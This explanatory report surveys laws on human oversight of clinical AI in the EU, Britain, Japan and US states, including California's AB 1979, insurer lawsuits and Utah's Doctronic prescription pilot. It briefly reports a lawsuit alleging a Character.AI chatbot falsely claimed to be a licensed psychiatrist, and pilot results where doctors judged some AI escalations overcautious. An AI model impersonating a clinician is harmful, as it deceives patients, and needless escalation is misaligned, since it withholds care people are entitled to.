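Paul, Weiss's *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which AI systems are high-risk. In its response, the industry association MedTech Europe warned of legal uncertainty over devices that combine AI with fixed rules, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). Many hospital tools work this way, for example by using machine learning to calculate a risk and then a fixed rule to decide whom to alert.

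### Later deadlines and a proposed revision

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act with a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July, days before the first of them would have taken effect. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the new deadlines as fixed. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, sets them beside the old ones:

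| Type of system | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in Annex III, such as emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A triage tool that is also a medical device seems to belong in both rows, so a careful developer would work to the earlier date. Tools already on the market by their date generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. The National Law Review warns companies not to treat the Omnibus as a broad pause in regulation. The warning is fair for medical software, because the device regulation applies in the meantime.

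In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a larger change, a revision of the device regulation that would put more software in lower classes. It would also move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act, where the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly, though the Commission could later write similar requirements into the device rules. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the Omnibus amended three existing regulations, but not the device regulation. The revision therefore remains a separate proposal that the European Parliament and the member states' governments would have to approve.

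If they did, Article 14 might never apply directly to most of the tools described here. Emergency triage would remain in Annex III, unless legislators changed that too. Delaying the human oversight duty by a year weakens oversight much less than removing the duty and leaving its replacement to later rules. The proposal has a reasonable aim, since notified bodies are slow and expensive and a small company may otherwise have to satisfy two overlapping laws. But software that moved down to class I would also lose its independent assessment.

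### The GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises.

The rules for health data are stricter. A hospital may use them in a solely automated decision only with the patient's explicit consent, or where a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest, and in both cases it must protect the patient's rights. Neither the usual legal ground for using records to provide care nor the ground for saving the life of someone unable to consent is enough. Software that decided by itself whether an unconscious patient got an intensive care bed would therefore need a specific law permitting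 it.

Most prediction tools fall outside Article 22 because a clinician decides what to do. It is less clear whether that is enough when the clinician simply follows the score. The closest legal authority comes from banking. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that people will repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only a general account. It argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision.

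In December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The judges reasoned that otherwise nobody would have to give the applicant an explanation, because the bank did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA, which did, could say that it had made no decision.

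Hospitals can end up in the same position. If a triage committee always gives the ventilator to the patient with the highest predicted survival, the prediction in effect determines who gets it. A doctor who examines everyone the sepsis tool flags and treats a small share of them is not drawing strongly on the score. The Court of Justice has yet to apply the ruling to a clinical score, and the comparison isn't exact, because SCHUFA sold its scores to a separate company while a hospital often runs the tool itself. When the hospital runs the tool, a court would probably ask whether the clinician's involvement was meaningful. European data protection authorities advise that, for involvement to be meaningful, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

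A hospital could defend itself by recording what its doctors thought before they saw the score, or by showing that they override the score for reasons that appear in the patient's notes.

If Article 22 does apply, the patient is also entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025 the Court of Justice explained what this means, in a case about an Austrian woman whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract. The company must explain, in a form she can understand, which of her data it used and how, and a formula alone is not enough.

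### British device rules

Medical devices in Great Britain are subject to the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. The 2002 regulations implemented older EU directives and have no equivalent of Rule 11. As a result, much of the software that would need a notified body in the EU is in class I in Britain, and its manufacturer certifies it without outside assessment. The manufacturer must still have evidence that the device is safe for its intended use. MHRA's *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device* states that this includes dealing with bias and the risk that a tool will not work on new groups of patients. Since June 2025, manufacturers have also had stronger duties to monitor devices after sale.

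None of these rules requires a clinician to approve what a tool recommends. In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent National Commission to advise on replacing them. Its chair, Alastair Denniston, also worked on the Kenyan trial of AI in primary care. The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, after hearing from more than 12,000 people.

The most novel proposal is staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint to accelerate safe* (2026) compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, and the developer would get fuller authorisation only after the model had performed safely. The Commission also wants continuous monitoring, a way for the public to look up safety problems with a particular tool, and stronger enforcement powers for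 the MHRA. Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* adds that manufacturers and hospitals should set out their respective responsibilities in contracts, that hospitals should train their staff, and that Britain should adopt predetermined change control plans like the FDA's.

Staged authorisation would fill a gap, because it is hard to predict from a test how nurses will respond to a tool. But the approach depends on supervisors catching errors during the first stage. If they accept most of the model's output, it could pass that stage with little evidence of how well it works.

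Patient Safety Learning, a charity, reports that respondents to the Commission's call for evidence strongly agreed that AI should not be fully responsible for clinical decisions, and that patients expected a clinician to check and validate any decision involving AI. The Health Foundation held workshops with 78 members of the public and found that they put accuracy first and treated human oversight as a critical condition. The recommendations that the MHRA highlights focus more on monitoring the tool than on having a clinician approve each decision, which might disappoint some of these people.

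Clinicians were worried about their own liability. *Clarity on AI responsibilities in healthcare needed, National Commission says* (Bone, 2026) reports the Commission's view that professionals need to know their responsibilities when they use AI. Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare* quotes Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors, welcoming the Commission's warning that clinicians could become a "liability sink" for AI failures. The idea is close to Elish's moral crumple zone.

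Two-thirds of the companies that answered the call for evidence said the current rules restrict innovation, according to techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted*. The technology industry association welcomed a proposal that would give developers some relief by clarifying when administrative software and certain low-risk decision support are not medical devices. This could move Britain closer to the American approach of leaving some tools to the clinicians who use them, depending on which tools count as low-risk.

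The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026) records that the UK government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026. This did not immediately change the law, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026). The MHRA named ten priorities for the next year, including stronger checks after sale and clearer accountability. It also opened a third round of AI Airlock, a scheme for testing AI devices under the regulator's supervision, according to Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026).

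The remaining changes will require new legislation. Arnold & Porter report that a health bill would let the government create a licensing system in which the MHRA might assess devices directly instead of relying on outside approval bodies, but that later regulations would have to settle the details.

### Automated decisions in British law

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then loosened its limits on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The main changes took effect in February 2026. Organisations previously needed a narrow exception to make significant decisions by software alone. They may now generally do so if they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention.

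The change makes little difference to clinical prediction because the Act keeps the tighter rule for sensitive data, including health data. A hospital still needs either the patient's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and a basis in law or contract.

The Act defines the boundary more clearly. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it, and any assessment of whether involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. A doctor who approves a risk score without looking at the patient's notes would find it hard to show meaningful involvement. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so a future government could tighten or loosen the test without a new Act of Parliament. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA judgment but do not have to follow it.

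### WHO guidance

The World Health Organization (WHO) published six principles for AI in health in 2021. The first is to protect human autonomy, by which WHO means that people should stay in control of health systems and medical decisions. This principle also covers patients' privacy and informed consent. The guidance also recommends a "human warranty", under which patients and clinicians help to evaluate a tool before and after it is introduced.

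In January 2024 WHO added guidance on large multimodal models, which can take in text, images and other data and include the models behind chatbots. It makes more than 40 recommendations. Governments should assign an agency to assess and approve these models for use in health, and should require independent audits after their release. Developers should involve patients and clinicians from the start and design models for well-defined tasks. The risks listed in the guidance include automation bias, false answers and biased training data.

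These WHO principles are not binding, although WHO can make binding rules and its member states have adopted some. One such set, the International Health Regulations, obliges countries to notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international health emergency. WHO can also ask a government to verify reports from other sources, which could include an alert from an AI system that scans the news. International law therefore covers the required response to a suspected outbreak more fully than the required response to a prediction about one patient. A health ministry that wants to use the autonomy principle has to put it into national law, and must then decide whether human control means a doctor's approval in every case or supervision of the system.

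### Japan's rule on the physician's final judgment

In Japan, Article 17 of the Medical Practitioners' Act bars anyone but a physician from practising medicine, with a penalty of up to three years in prison. In December 2018 the health ministry stated in a notice on how the article applies to AI that a physician who uses a program to support diagnosis or treatment is still the one who diagnoses and treats, and is responsible for the final judgment.

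The ministry was interpreting an existing law and had in mind software that offers information during a consultation. Its notice still goes further than professional guidance in some other countries. In Australia, for example, the agency that regulates health practitioners expects them to apply human judgment to AI outputs and understand the tools they use, as Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare* explains. These expectations are guidance on meeting their professional obligations.

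Japan's notice requires a physician to make the final decision but gives her no right to training, time or information about how the tool works. If she accepts a wrong recommendation after 30 seconds' thought, she has still made the final judgment that the notice requires, and is responsible for it. The EU's AI Act does not reserve the decision to a physician, but it will require hospitals to train and support the people overseeing the tool, and Article 14 will require developers to give them much of the information about how it works.

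## US state laws on licensed judgment, and liability for errors

Japan's rule on the physician's final judgment is part of its national law on who may practise medicine. The United States has no such national law, because the states license clinicians. Under federal device law, the FDA decides whether a company may sell a sepsis tool and for what purpose, but state law determines who may diagnose sepsis and order antibiotics. FDA authorisation therefore does not permit software to practise medicine.

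The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of a bill on clinical AI explains that only a natural person licensed by one of the state's two medical boards may practise medicine in California. Doctors there may use AI, and they may treat a patient they have never met in person if that meets the normal standard of care. Even before the bill, software could not lawfully replace a doctor. The harder problem was how much of a doctor's work software could do before the doctor's approval became a formality.

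### What AB 1979 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed that bill, AB 1979, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to hospitals and other health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices. GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026) gives the final text, which has three main rules:

- The organisation must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed clinician "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" whenever the output of a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care.
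- It may not use AI to perform independently any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person.
- It may not use AI to direct or guide unlicensed staff in performing such a function.

The first rule covers AI that produces a prediction, recommendation or similar output to help with diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. A machine-learning sepsis alert clearly qualifies. An alert based on a fixed rule, such as the SCREEN trial's requirement of two signs out of three, may not, because California defines AI as a system that infers from its inputs how to produce an output. A flu forecast that a hospital uses only to plan staffing probably falls outside the law.

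The second rule doesn't list the reserved functions, so a hospital has to look them up in the licensing laws. Prescribing antibiotics is a reserved function, but calculating a risk score probably isn't, as long as a clinician decides how to respond to the score.

Under AB 1979, a hospital has to protect a clinician's ability to use her judgment, but the first rule doesn't require her to use it in every case. Several summaries make the law sound stricter. KALW's *This bill could put limits on AI in healthcare* (2026) reported that a doctor or nurse would have to have the final say, and the law firm Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026) puts the bill under the heading "The Clinician Makes the Final Call".

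The law exempts documentation and communication that involve no professional judgment, such as reminders and messages telling patients that their records have changed. Software that books appointments, takes payments or provides educational material is also outside the definition of decision support, as long as the task doesn't require a licence. Trainees may use AI tools in a supervised course while they work towards a licence.

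The medical boards can act against doctors who break the rules. If a violation amounts to practising without a licence, the relevant board can also seek a court order to stop it. The section sets no fine and gives patients no new right to sue, though it leaves the boards' other powers intact. A separate part of the law extends California's medical privacy rules to companies that offer health chatbots to consumers. The law firm Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) notes that such a company counts as a health care provider only for those rules.

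### How the bill changed, and whether batch approval complies

The California Nurses Association sponsored AB 1979, and early versions were much tougher. One would have barred AI from replacing a licensed professional's judgment at all. After strong opposition, legislators substituted the wording of April 2026, which the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) of that draft describes. They later softened it again:

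| | April draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions based only on AI | Banned | No express ban |
| Clinician's judgment | She must exercise it when she reviews and approves a decision based on AI output | Her employer must take reasonable steps so that she can exercise it |
| AI acting alone | No separate rule | May not perform a licensed clinical function |
| Educating patients | A clinical decision | Educational material is mostly outside the definition of decision support |
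| Penalties | Up to $2,500 per violation, plus court orders against unlicensed practice | Action by the boards, plus court orders against unlicensed practice |

In April, the bill's opponents included Kaiser Permanente, which runs hospitals and a health plan, and Epic, which makes the sepsis models. The state's hospital and medical associations opposed the draft unless legislators amended it. The hospitals were neutral by the time the bill passed, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* (2026). KALW reported that hospital groups, health plans and technology companies had objected to the bill's definition of AI, which they said could cover widely used tools that were already regulated.

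Suppose software drafts medication changes for 200 patients with high blood pressure, and a doctor approves them all with one click. If she had looked at nothing else, this would almost certainly have been illegal under the April draft, because the decisions would have rested solely on the software and she would have exercised no judgment.

Under the enacted law, the answer depends on how much time and control the clinic gave her. If she had time to open each record and could reject any change, the clinic may well have taken reasonable steps, even if she opened none of them. If it gave her ten minutes for the whole batch, or three seconds per patient, it could hardly claim that she retained the ability to judge each case. A medical board could also argue under the second rule that the software had in effect prescribed the drugs. The clinic would reply that a licensed doctor had approved every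 one. The text doesn't settle that dispute, and no court has interpreted it.

Older law would put the doctor at risk in any case. California requires an appropriate examination and a medical reason before anyone prescribes, and it holds doctors to the standard of care however they reach their decisions.

The April wording was also weak, because a doctor who glanced at one line of the record could say that her decision was not based "solely" on the software. European courts have had to deal with the same loophole. The enacted wording sets a lower standard for each decision, but it puts the duty on the employer, which controls the staffing and buys the software. Whether it protects patients will depend on what the boards accept as reasonable steps. Time per approval would be a good first measure because record systems already log it, but testing whether doctors catch planted errors would give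 better evidence.

### Bias under SB 503

Newsom signed a companion law, SB 503, on the same day. The Assembly had passed it 70 to 1, and the Senate had approved the final version 39 to 0. Under the law (GovBuddy, *SB 503*, 2026), developers and health care organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify decision support tools with a known or foreseeable risk of biased impacts, meaning worse access, care or outcomes for someone because of a protected characteristic such as race, sex or disability. Developers must try to reduce the risk, and organisations that use the tools must monitor them regularly and take proportionate steps to reduce it too.

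The federal duty to look for discriminatory tools covers only tools that use a protected characteristic as an input. SB 503 has no such limit, so it could cover a tool like the spending-based one that underestimated the needs of Black patients. However, the law requires only reasonable efforts, which may not include the kind of analysis that exposed that tool's bias.

Developers of the tools identified as risky must also describe the training data, how they tested the tool and how hospitals should monitor it. This would replace some of the information that clinicians would lose if the federal government abolished model cards. But developers can provide much of it as "high-level summaries", and a developer that sees no foreseeable risk of bias doesn't have to provide it. A hospital that builds a tool for its own use doesn't have to write the documents if it already has equivalent information.

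### Insurers that refuse treatment

An earlier California law, SB 1120, in force since January 2025, covers insurers that refuse to pay for care, which AB 1979 does not. It requires a licensed doctor or other licensed professional to decide whether care is medically necessary, as BenefitsPRO's *California governor vetoes PBM bill and private equity deal review bill* (2024) reported. Software may sort requests and compare them with guidelines, but it may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The professional must be competent in the clinical issue and consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

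These details matter because an insurer can have a doctor sign every refusal without considering the claims. In March 2023, ProPublica reported that Cigna, a large insurer, used software to compare treatments with a list of acceptable diagnoses. The software sent mismatches to company doctors, who could reject them in batches without opening a patient's file. Internal records showed that the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total, compared with 15,000 hours if they had spent three minutes on each claim.

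Cigna replied that the software did simple matching and was not AI, and that it reviewed claims after patients had received treatment. Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of their case to proceed, including the argument that their plans had promised them a decision by a medical director.

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, faces a lawsuit in Minnesota over nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long an older patient will need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs claim that UnitedHealth used these estimates to end coverage too soon, and that more than 90% of the refusals patients appealed were reversed. The share of all refusals that were wrong may be lower, because by the lawsuit's figures only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and those with strong cases are more likely to.

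In 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers at the UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the tool wanted staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, which is less than five hours for a 20-day stay. If the report is accurate, staff could formally depart from the prediction but had little freedom to do so. UnitedHealth says that the tool only helps to plan care and that its doctors decide on coverage under Medicare's criteria.

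In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrode them. He kept two contract claims, which allege that UnitedHealth broke a promise to have clinical staff and doctors make these decisions. The two sides have since disputed which internal documents the company must hand over. Both judges ruled at an early stage, when a court assumes the allegations are true, so neither has found that software replaced a doctor's judgment.

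SB 1120 would have been little help to the Minnesota patients even if they had lived in California, because they had Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal programme for older people, and federal rules govern those plans. These rules already require a doctor or another suitable professional to review a refusal on medical grounds and to consider the individual patient. States also generally can't regulate the health plans of employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, and these plans include about two-thirds of Americans with cover through a job.

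Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Indiana, Iowa and Nebraska also restrict insurers' use of AI without a clinician, according to the National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026). In the summer of 2026, members of Congress introduced two bills that would cover employers' plans and Medicare Advantage. Medicare has been testing AI-assisted review of certain procedures in six states since January 2026. The companies that run the reviews must have a clinician make each refusal, but they receive a share of the savings, which gives them a reason to hire clinicians who refuse quickly.

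### Therapy, chatbots and mental health screening

An August 2025 law made Illinois one of the first states to restrict AI in psychotherapy. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy there, but they may use AI for administrative work and some supporting tasks. They must review and approve any treatment plan AI produces, and may not let it talk to patients as a therapist would. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000.

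The National Law Review compares the Illinois law with those of other states:

| State | Therapy from software | What a therapist may use AI for |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Therapy must come from a qualified professional | Treatment plans, if she approves them; not detecting emotions or mental states |
| Maine | Therapy must come from a qualified professional | Treatment plans, if she approves them |
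| Colorado | Companies may not present AI as a therapist | Treatment plans, if she approves them |
| Rhode Island | Therapy must come from a qualified professional | Not treatment plans, with limited exceptions |
| Nevada | Companies may not offer AI mental health chatbots | Generally only administrative tasks |

Utah, by contrast, permits mental health chatbots that disclose that they are AI.

The Illinois ban on using AI to detect mental states has no exception for a therapist who checks the result. It could therefore prevent a therapist from using software that analyzes a patient's voice for signs of suicidal intent, even as a prompt to ask the patient about it. If such a tool proved accurate, the ban would be hard to justify. The ban less clearly covers a risk score based on past diagnoses and prescriptions, which may not count as detecting a mental state.

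California legislators passed a similar bill, SB 903, in 2026, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. He objected that it would require clinicians to directly approve even routine screening results. Its supporters wanted to keep clinicians involved in care, but a therapist who has to approve hundreds of routine results may stop reading them. The bill's author plans to reintroduce it.

States can also use their ordinary licensing laws against chatbots. In 2026 Pennsylvania and its medical board sued Character.AI, which lets people create and talk to chatbots that play characters, for the unlicensed practice of medicine. The state alleges that one chatbot told an investigator it was a licensed psychiatrist and gave a false licence number. Character.AI says that its characters are fictional and that it warns users not to rely on them for professional advice. California has a law, *Assembly Bill No.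 489* (2025), that specifically addresses AI's use of terms that falsely imply a health care licence.

A chatbot's claim to hold a licence is fairly easy to prove. It would be harder to decide whether a chatbot is practising medicine if it never claims to be a doctor but tells someone that he probably doesn't need to go to a hospital.

The dispute over Kaiser's mental health screening concerns the third rule of AB 1979, on unlicensed staff. The National Union of Healthcare Workers, which represents Kaiser's therapists in California, has complained that Kaiser replaced screening by licensed clinicians with online questionnaires and scripted questions from unlicensed staff. The union fears that patients at risk of suicide will wait too long for care or go to the wrong service. Kaiser replies that AI does not make care decisions or replace its clinicians' assessments. The union has also been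 in a labour dispute with Kaiser, so it has its own reasons to want more work reserved for its members.

From January, the outcome of such a dispute could depend on where screening ends and clinical assessment begins. A receptionist who reads out a questionnaire and passes the answers to a therapist is probably not performing a licensed function. If software scores the answers and shows her which callers can wait three weeks, she may be carrying out an assessment under its direction, which AB 1979 forbids. Whether the software uses AI or fixed rules would also matter.

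### When a clinician is liable

Licensing boards punish misconduct, but a patient who wants compensation normally has to sue. In a negligence case, the patient must show that the clinician owed them a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and caused them harm as a result. The standard is what reasonably careful clinicians would have done in the same circumstances. An AI tool's output is one of those circumstances, but it doesn't set the standard by itself.

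A doctor who follows a wrong output is not automatically negligent, but relying on the software doesn't excuse her either. Suppose a sepsis tool gives a low score to a man who has sepsis, and she sends him home. If he was feverish and confused with low blood pressure, and a careful doctor would have recognised the danger, she is probably liable. If he looked well and his tests were normal, she probably isn't.

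Courts would treat a doctor who rejects a correct output in much the same way. If only 13% of a tool's alerts are right, careful doctors will dismiss most of them. A court would ask whether the doctor checked the patient well enough before dismissing the alert. The doctor is in a worse position than if there had been no alert, because the patient can prove that the doctor was warned.

The patient must also prove that the clinician caused the harm, which is often difficult in cases of delay. Suppose that patients with a certain condition have a 30% risk of death if treatment is late and a 20% risk if it is prompt. Of every 30 who die after late treatment, 10 would have lived with prompt treatment, so the chance that the delay caused a given death is one in three. Courts usually require a probability above 50%, so the family of a patient who died would usually lose. Some states let families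 recover part of the damages for the lost chance of survival, but California generally doesn't.

Few American courts have decided cases about clinical AI, so researchers have used mock jurors to estimate how such cases might go. In an experiment that Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When the radiologist had used no AI, 56% sided with the patient. The share was 73% when an AI tool had detected the bleed and 50% when the tool had missed it too, though the difference between 50% and 56% could have been due to chance. Participants who learned how often the AI raised false alarms were more forgiving of the radiologist who disagreed with it.

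In an earlier experiment by Tobia and colleagues, 2,000 American adults judged a doctor who accepted AI advice to give standard treatment as more reasonable than one who rejected it. When the AI recommended unusual treatment, rejecting the advice gave the doctor no similar protection. Online participants don't deliberate as a jury does or hear days of expert evidence, but both studies suggest that fear of lawsuits, like fear of blame, gives a doctor a reason to agree with the software.

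### When a hospital or developer is liable

A hospital is normally responsible for its employees' negligence. Many American doctors work in hospitals as independent contractors, which can complicate this, but a hospital also has its own duties. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's highest court said these were to maintain safe equipment, choose competent doctors, oversee the care they give and enforce adequate rules. Other states recognise similar duties. A hospital that copied another hospital's alert level without testing it, or ignored months of evidence that a tool was missing patients, could be liable under these principles even if the doctor on duty had acted reasonably.

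A patient can also sue the developer. Under product liability law, he might argue that the design was defective or that the company failed to warn of a known weakness, such as poor accuracy in patients with cancer. The company has several possible defences:

- Courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. In May 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, so far as they concerned the design of the app. The case later settled.
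- A maker of drugs or devices usually has to warn only the doctor, who is expected to pass the warning on to the patient.
- If the FDA gave a device full premarket approval, federal law blocks most such claims. It usually doesn't block them for devices that used the 510(k) process, as most AI devices have.

The developer can also blame the clinician. Lawyers call a later event a superseding cause if it is so unexpected that it would be unfair to hold the first party responsible for what followed. A developer might admit that its tool gave a dangerous recommendation but argue that the clinician's failure to override it was a superseding cause.

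That argument should be hard to win, because a later mistake generally has to be unforeseeable to count. Studies have repeatedly shown that even experienced doctors follow wrong AI advice, so a developer can hardly claim that such a mistake was unforeseeable. A company that told the FDA or its customers that a clinician would check each output would have a stronger case, but it would then have to explain why it expected the clinician to have the time and information to do so.

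### The vetoed AB 2575

California's AB 2575, which the nurses' association also sponsored, would have barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed a decision support tool from arguing that a clinician's failure to override it was a superseding cause. Newsom vetoed the bill on the day he signed AB 1979.

The June version of California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2575* (2026) would still have let defendants dispute that the tool caused the harm and present evidence that someone else was partly at fault. Under California law, each defendant generally pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. A developer that persuaded a jury to put 80% of the fault on the doctor would therefore have paid 20% of those damages, whereas with the superseding-cause defence it might pay nothing.

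AB 2575 would also have prohibited employers from punishing staff "based solely on" their decision to follow or override a tool. This would have complemented AB 1979, since nurses can't freely use their judgment if they risk dismissal for overriding the software. In *Nurses celebrate final passage of landmark A.I. bills*, National Nurses United presented the two bills together as a way to defend nurses' judgment and hold corporations accountable.

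According to Holland & Knight, Newsom considered the "solely" test impractical and said that the state's labour commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. Both criticisms are fair, because an employer can nearly always name a second reason for dismissing someone, and deciding whether an override was justified may take an expert panel. But they concern the retaliation rule and do not justify keeping the superseding-cause defence, so a narrower bill could deal with liability alone.

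The June version would also have let clinicians ask for a list of the tools their hospital used and a summary of how each worked and performed. The digest of the final bill, in CalMatters' *AB 2575* (2026), no longer mentions this provision. The bill will therefore protect California clinicians' ability to disagree with software but give them no right to learn how accurate it is.

California already bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A hospital there can't blame the software as an independent actor, but it can still try to blame the nurse who believed it. Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone describes this unfairness, which judges and juries must still deal with case by case.

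### The federal order on state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which calls for "a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too onerous. He also threatened some states' federal broadband funding and asked for proposals for a national law that would override state rules.

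Overriding a state law takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, not a presidential order, and Congress has not passed a general ban on state AI laws. So far the order has had little visible effect on the rules for clinicians and insurers. Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Indiana and Iowa passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2026, and Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont passed laws on AI in therapy. California's two new laws followed in September. When Newsom signed the session's last bills, he said the state had to do more "in the absence of federal leadership", according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*.

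The order has had more effect on broader laws. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Colorado law on AI in important decisions, including those about health care. Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one the next month. Opposition within the state had already delayed the original law, so the federal lawsuit was probably only part of the reason for the change.

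Rules such as AB 1979 may be harder to challenge, because states have long had the power to license clinicians and the law mainly governs how hospitals use a tool. SB 503 is more open to challenge because it also imposes duties on developers, many of which sell the same software in every state. California hospitals still have to prepare for both by 1 January.

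## Systems allowed to act without a clinician

Utah was suspending rules so that companies could try having AI do licensed clinical work by itself, while California was writing a ban on the practice. A 2024 Utah law lets the state's AI policy office and the agency that regulates a profession agree not to enforce certain rules against a company for a limited time. Their first clinical agreement, signed in October 2025, covers Doctronic, a New York company whose chatbot renews prescriptions.

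The programme's results published so far come from a period when a doctor had to approve every prescription renewal. The eventual aim is for AI to renew prescriptions without human oversight, and some early coverage, including Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, described the programme that way.

### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic's chatbot renew a drug for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. The chatbot may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. After a limited number of renewals, the patient must see a clinician in person or by video.

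*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 190 drugs are eligible, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and the blood thinner apixaban. The state has since removed two, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. One was flecainide, one of the heart drugs that raised the death rate in the 1980s trial described earlier.

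The patient first proves her identity and uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or its label. The system checks that the names match, then searches Surescripts, a national prescription network, for newer prescriptions. If one has a different dose, a Utah doctor takes over. Otherwise the chatbot asks how she takes the drug, what it is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests, allergies and current symptoms.

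If a patient's answers fit clinical guidelines, the system recommends a prescription renewal, which goes to the pharmacy labeled as AI-generated. It passes the case to a doctor if the answers conflict, suggest a complication or fall outside the guidelines. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

Much depends on what the patient remembers. For example, the right dose of apixaban depends partly on how well her kidneys work, and she may not know her last test result. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the state should require access to the health record kept by a patient's usual provider, and compares that access with the information clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair because many doctors renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient, but her own doctor will often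 have her test results on file.

### From full review to sampling

The pilot has three phases. In the first, a doctor approves each renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, the system sends renewals itself and a doctor reviews every one afterwards. In the third, doctors review only a sample, which the contract sets at 5–10% a month.

Under the original contract, the first phase covered the first 250 patients, whatever drugs they took. The state now requires 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs and must approve the move to the second phase. This is an improvement, because 250 renewals of mostly statins and blood pressure tablets would provide little evidence about blood thinners.

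Even 250 cases in one group can't rule out rare harm. If each renewal has a probability *p* of being dangerous, the chance of seeing no dangerous renewals in 250 is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰, which equals 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. So 250 safe renewals are compatible with a danger rate of about one in 80. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 safe renewals in a row.

The pilot was still in its first phase when Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported its five-month results. In July 2026, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The state's October FAQ did not report that any drug group had moved past the first phase. The contract's first 12 months ended that month, and the FAQ said the office would have to decide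 on any extension.

### The five-month results

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the results as percentages of percentages. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It escalated the other 28%, and the doctor thought 31% of the escalations were overcautious. For every 100 requests, this works out as:

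| AI's response | Doctor's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information, such as a laboratory result | 6 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 19 |
| Escalate | Thought it overcautious | 9 |

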